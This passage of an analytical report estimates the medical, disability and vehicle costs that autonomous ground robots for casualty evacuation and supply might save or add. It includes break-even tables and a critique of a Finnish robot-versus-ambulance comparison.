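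Disability payments could add more than that. In 2025 a single veteran with a 50% disability rating received about $1,100 a month, or roughly $530,000 over 40 years. But preventing a wound doesn't save all of this, because many veterans without combat wounds also receive payments. In the matched sample, 68.5% of the injured and 27.3% of the uninjured were in the VA's top priority group, which generally requires a rating of at least 50%. If the injuries explain that gap, each one adds on average:

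(0.685 − 0.273) × $530,000 ≈ $220,000

An averted injury would then save about $390,000 in care and payments. The figure could be higher, since payments for some ratings are far higher than for a 50% rating and medical costs continue after the first decade. It could also be lower, because money spent in 2060 is worth less to the government than money spent today.

Severe injuries cost much more. Edwards, Phillip and colleagues (2015), in *What Is the Magnitude and Long-term Economic Cost of Care*, estimated costs for 265 British soldiers who lost limbs in Afghanistan. Over 40 years, trauma care, rehabilitation and artificial limbs would cost £0.87 million ($1.34 million) for a soldier who lost one leg below the knee, and £1.60 million for one who lost both legs above the knee. These figures exclude wheelchairs, lost earnings and later illnesses. For combat-related brain injuries, *Long-Term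 Healthcare Expenditures Following Combat-Related Traumatic Brain Injury* (2022) reports total spending six to seven times as high as for service members hospitalized for reasons unrelated to combat.

### Why saving lives can raise medical spending

Francis's argument holds for a robot that keeps a healthy soldier from being wounded. But a robot that rescues someone who would otherwise have died increases medical costs, because the survivor needs care.

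change in medical spending = added survivors × cost of their care − injuries averted × cost per injury

The last section's rough assumptions for Ukraine's Third Army Corps gave 60 extra survivors among the wounded and about 68 non-fatal injuries averted among the people who would have carried supplies. At $390,000 each, averting those injuries would save about $27 million. If each survivor's care cost as much as a below-knee amputation, the rescues would add about $80 million. The corps would have saved 60 lives and raised medical spending by $53 million. (Ukraine pays much less for care than the United States or Britain, but that would lower both sides of the sum.)

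Edwards and colleagues write that in Afghanistan, too, better armour, better early treatment and faster evacuation meant that more soldiers survived with very severe wounds, including multiple amputations. Sun, Hirushan and colleagues (2026) report in *Integrative Rehabilitation for War-Related Polytrauma* that people in Ukraine are also surviving injuries that used to be fatal, and cite a projection that more than 1.2 million Ukrainian veterans will eventually need long-term support.

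Medical spending is a bad measure of an evacuation programme because patients who die before reaching hospital cost the least to treat. A sensible analysis would also put a value on the lives saved. American regulators typically use more than $10 million for each death prevented. At that rate, 60 lives would be worth at least $600 million, which would easily justify the $53 million.

Robots can also affect how badly injured survivors are. A robot that arrives before a tourniquet has been on too long could save the leg and avoid much of the cost of an amputation. Sun and colleagues cite British data in which prompt specialist rehabilitation saved about £500,000 over the lifetime of a very severely injured patient, partly by keeping people out of nursing homes. Those savings came from treatment after evacuation, but they show how expensive delay can be. A slow journey by robot could make injuries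 worse and raise costs.

### How many injuries must a programme prevent?

The net cost of using autonomous vehicles is the cost of the vehicles, replacements for those lost, operators, maintenance, communications and testing, minus what the older method would have cost.

A hypothetical unit keeps ten evacuation and supply robots in service and runs 1,000 missions a year. The low robot price comes from a Finnish study described below, and the high one is the rough price of a TALON bomb-disposal robot. The loss rates, about 3% and 7% of missions, are those of Ukraine's 92nd and 32nd Brigades. The number of operators is based on the 32nd Brigade's ratio of ten pilots to five robots. The other inputs are assumptions.

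| Cost in the first year | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Ten robots, at $60,000 or $103,000 each | $0.6 million | $1.0 million |
| Replacements for 33 or 70 lost robots | $2.0 million | $7.2 million |
| Twenty operators, at $100,000 or $200,000 each (assumed) | $2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Maintenance, communications and testing (assumed) | $0.4 million | $1.8 million |
| Total | $5.0 million | $14.0 million |

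Replacing lost robots costs several times as much as buying the original ten. An army that budgeted only for the purchase would run out of robots within months.

If the programme adds no survivors and saves nothing on other vehicles, the break-even point is its cost divided by what each averted injury saves:

| Saving per averted injury | Break-even, low case | Break-even, high case |
|---|---|---|
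| $171,000 (about a decade of care) | 30 injuries | 82 injuries |
| $390,000 (care plus average extra disability payments) | 13 injuries | 36 injuries |
| $1.34 million (below-knee amputation) | 4 injuries | 11 injuries |

Under the last section's assumptions, 1,000 robot missions prevent between 4 and 27 non-fatal injuries. If the average injury costs $390,000, the programme could pay for itself by preventing injuries, but only if the robots are fairly cheap and the trips they replace are quite dangerous. If medical care is the only saving, it wouldn't pay for itself even in the best case. For each extra survivor whose care costs $1.34 million, the programme would have to prevent between three and four more injuries to break even.

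Savings on vehicles could exceed savings on medical care. A modern American armoured ambulance was quoted at $1.8 million in 2013. If the robots prevented the loss of three such ambulances a year, the savings would cover the cost of the low-case programme even if the robots prevented no injuries. A unit that would otherwise use old pickup trucks would save far less.

### A hundred casualties in an hour

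The price of that ambulance comes from *Casualty Evacuation Process Comparison of Single Patient Evacuation With Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Laine, Okkonen and colleagues, 2025). Laine and colleagues calculated how many vehicles an army would need to move 100 casualties from the front to an aid station within 60 minutes. Their robot is the Laykka, the Finnish model also used in the simulated battles of Halme and colleagues. It carries one person, takes two minutes to load and travels at 5 to 30 km/h. The armoured ambulance carries five people on average, takes ten minutes to load and travels at 30 to 60 km/h.

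At a distance of 5 km and a speed of 30 km/h, a robot that starts at the front takes 12 minutes to move its first casualty and 22 minutes for each one after that, including the drive back to the front. It can move three people in an hour, so the army needs 34 robots. An ambulance takes 30 minutes for a round trip, so it can make two trips and move ten people in an hour.

| Distance and robot speed | Robots | Cost of robots | Ambulances, at 30 km/h | Cost of ambulances |
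|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km, 5 km/h | 50 | $3.0 million | 5 | $9 million |
| 1 km, 30 km/h | 10 | $0.6 million | 5 | $9 million |
| 5 km, 30 km/h | 34 | $2.0 million | 10 | $18 million |
| 10 km, 30 km/h | 100 | $6.0 million | 20 | $36 million |

The robots look far cheaper than the ambulances. Laine and colleagues arbitrarily chose a price of $60,000 per robot, based on similar vehicles, but at 10 km the ambulances would be cheaper only if each robot cost more than $360,000. If the robots had to start from the aid station, as the ambulances do, the number needed at 5 km would rise from 34 to 50, but they would still cost a small fraction of what the ambulances cost.

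The paper has two apparent errors. Its figures for the cost per evacuation are ten times too high by its own formula, which gives $60,000 per casualty for the robots at 10 km, not $600,000. It also gives 4.8 km as the distance at which slow robots and ambulances cost the same, but by its formulas the robots would still cost only a third as much there. Beyond about 4.8 km, a robot moving at 5 km/h can no longer deliver even one casualty within the hour.

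More seriously, the comparison covers only the purchase price. It also assumes that the robots drive themselves and that the enemy destroys none of them. If 100 robots needed two operators each, as in the 32nd Brigade, the army would need 200 people, compared with 40 for 20 ambulances with a driver and a medic each. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, the extra 160 people would use up the robots' $30 million price advantage in less than two years. However, the ambulances are bigger targets, and the robots could start work during the fighting. Laine and colleagues recommend using both. They leave survival rates and the need for care to future studies, so they do not estimate medical savings.

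### Where the savings go

The purchase price leaves out other costs besides operators. A NATO research group led by Britain, with members from Sweden and Estonia, developed a method for finding them. One member, Murumets (2021), published a summary in Estonian, *Autonoomsete süsteemide kulumõjud* ("The cost effects of autonomous systems"). The direct costs run from development to disposal. Linked costs include training instructors, creating new specialist jobs and changing buildings and supply chains. Indirect costs arise elsewhere in the force. For example, if an army moves its best mechanics to the robots, less skilled people have to maintain its other vehicles, which may then cost more to run.

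Murumets concludes that automating limited, well-understood tasks can save money, but that large savings from using autonomous systems throughout a country's defence are still a "distant dream". The first system of a new type may cost more than keeping the old one. He also complains that promises of savings in official documents usually lack evidence. A US Army document from 2016 contains three such promises but no explanation of how the robots would produce the savings.

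Murumets's summary is five years old, and since then the software has improved and production has grown. Ukraine now uses thousands of ground robots, many of them to carry supplies over the last stretch to the front, a task he considered promising. But even cheaper robots with better software still require training, spare parts and repair crews.

Armed forces also tend to put their savings into new capabilities. Daniel Vardiman, a US Navy officer writing for the Atlantic Council, gives the example of the five-inch gun on American destroyers. It took between 15 and 27 sailors to operate in the Second World War, and now takes six. Yet a destroyer still has a crew of 300 to 400, because the Navy gave the ships new jobs such as missile defence.

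Drones can also cost less per hour without reducing total spending. By the Pentagon's rates, an hour of flight costs $737 for an MQ-9 drone and about 30 times as much, $22,397, for a crewed U-2 spy plane. But Vardiman points out that the MQ-9's predecessor did a somewhat different job from the U-2, and that demand for that predecessor soared. Underwater gliders likewise add to a navy's spending when they watch water that wasn't patrolled before. They save almost nothing in medical costs, because few sailors are wounded during submarine surveillance.

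None of these works measures medical savings from uncrewed systems. Francis asserted them, Laine and colleagues compared purchase prices, and Murumets described how to count costs. The United States already has much of the data for a proper test, because Stewart and colleagues linked a military register of combat injuries to the VA's spending on each patient. Researchers could add these costs to the comparison of brigades suggested in the last section. They would also need to count the people who died before reaching a hospital, or a unit whose robots rescued more of its wounded would look more expensive.
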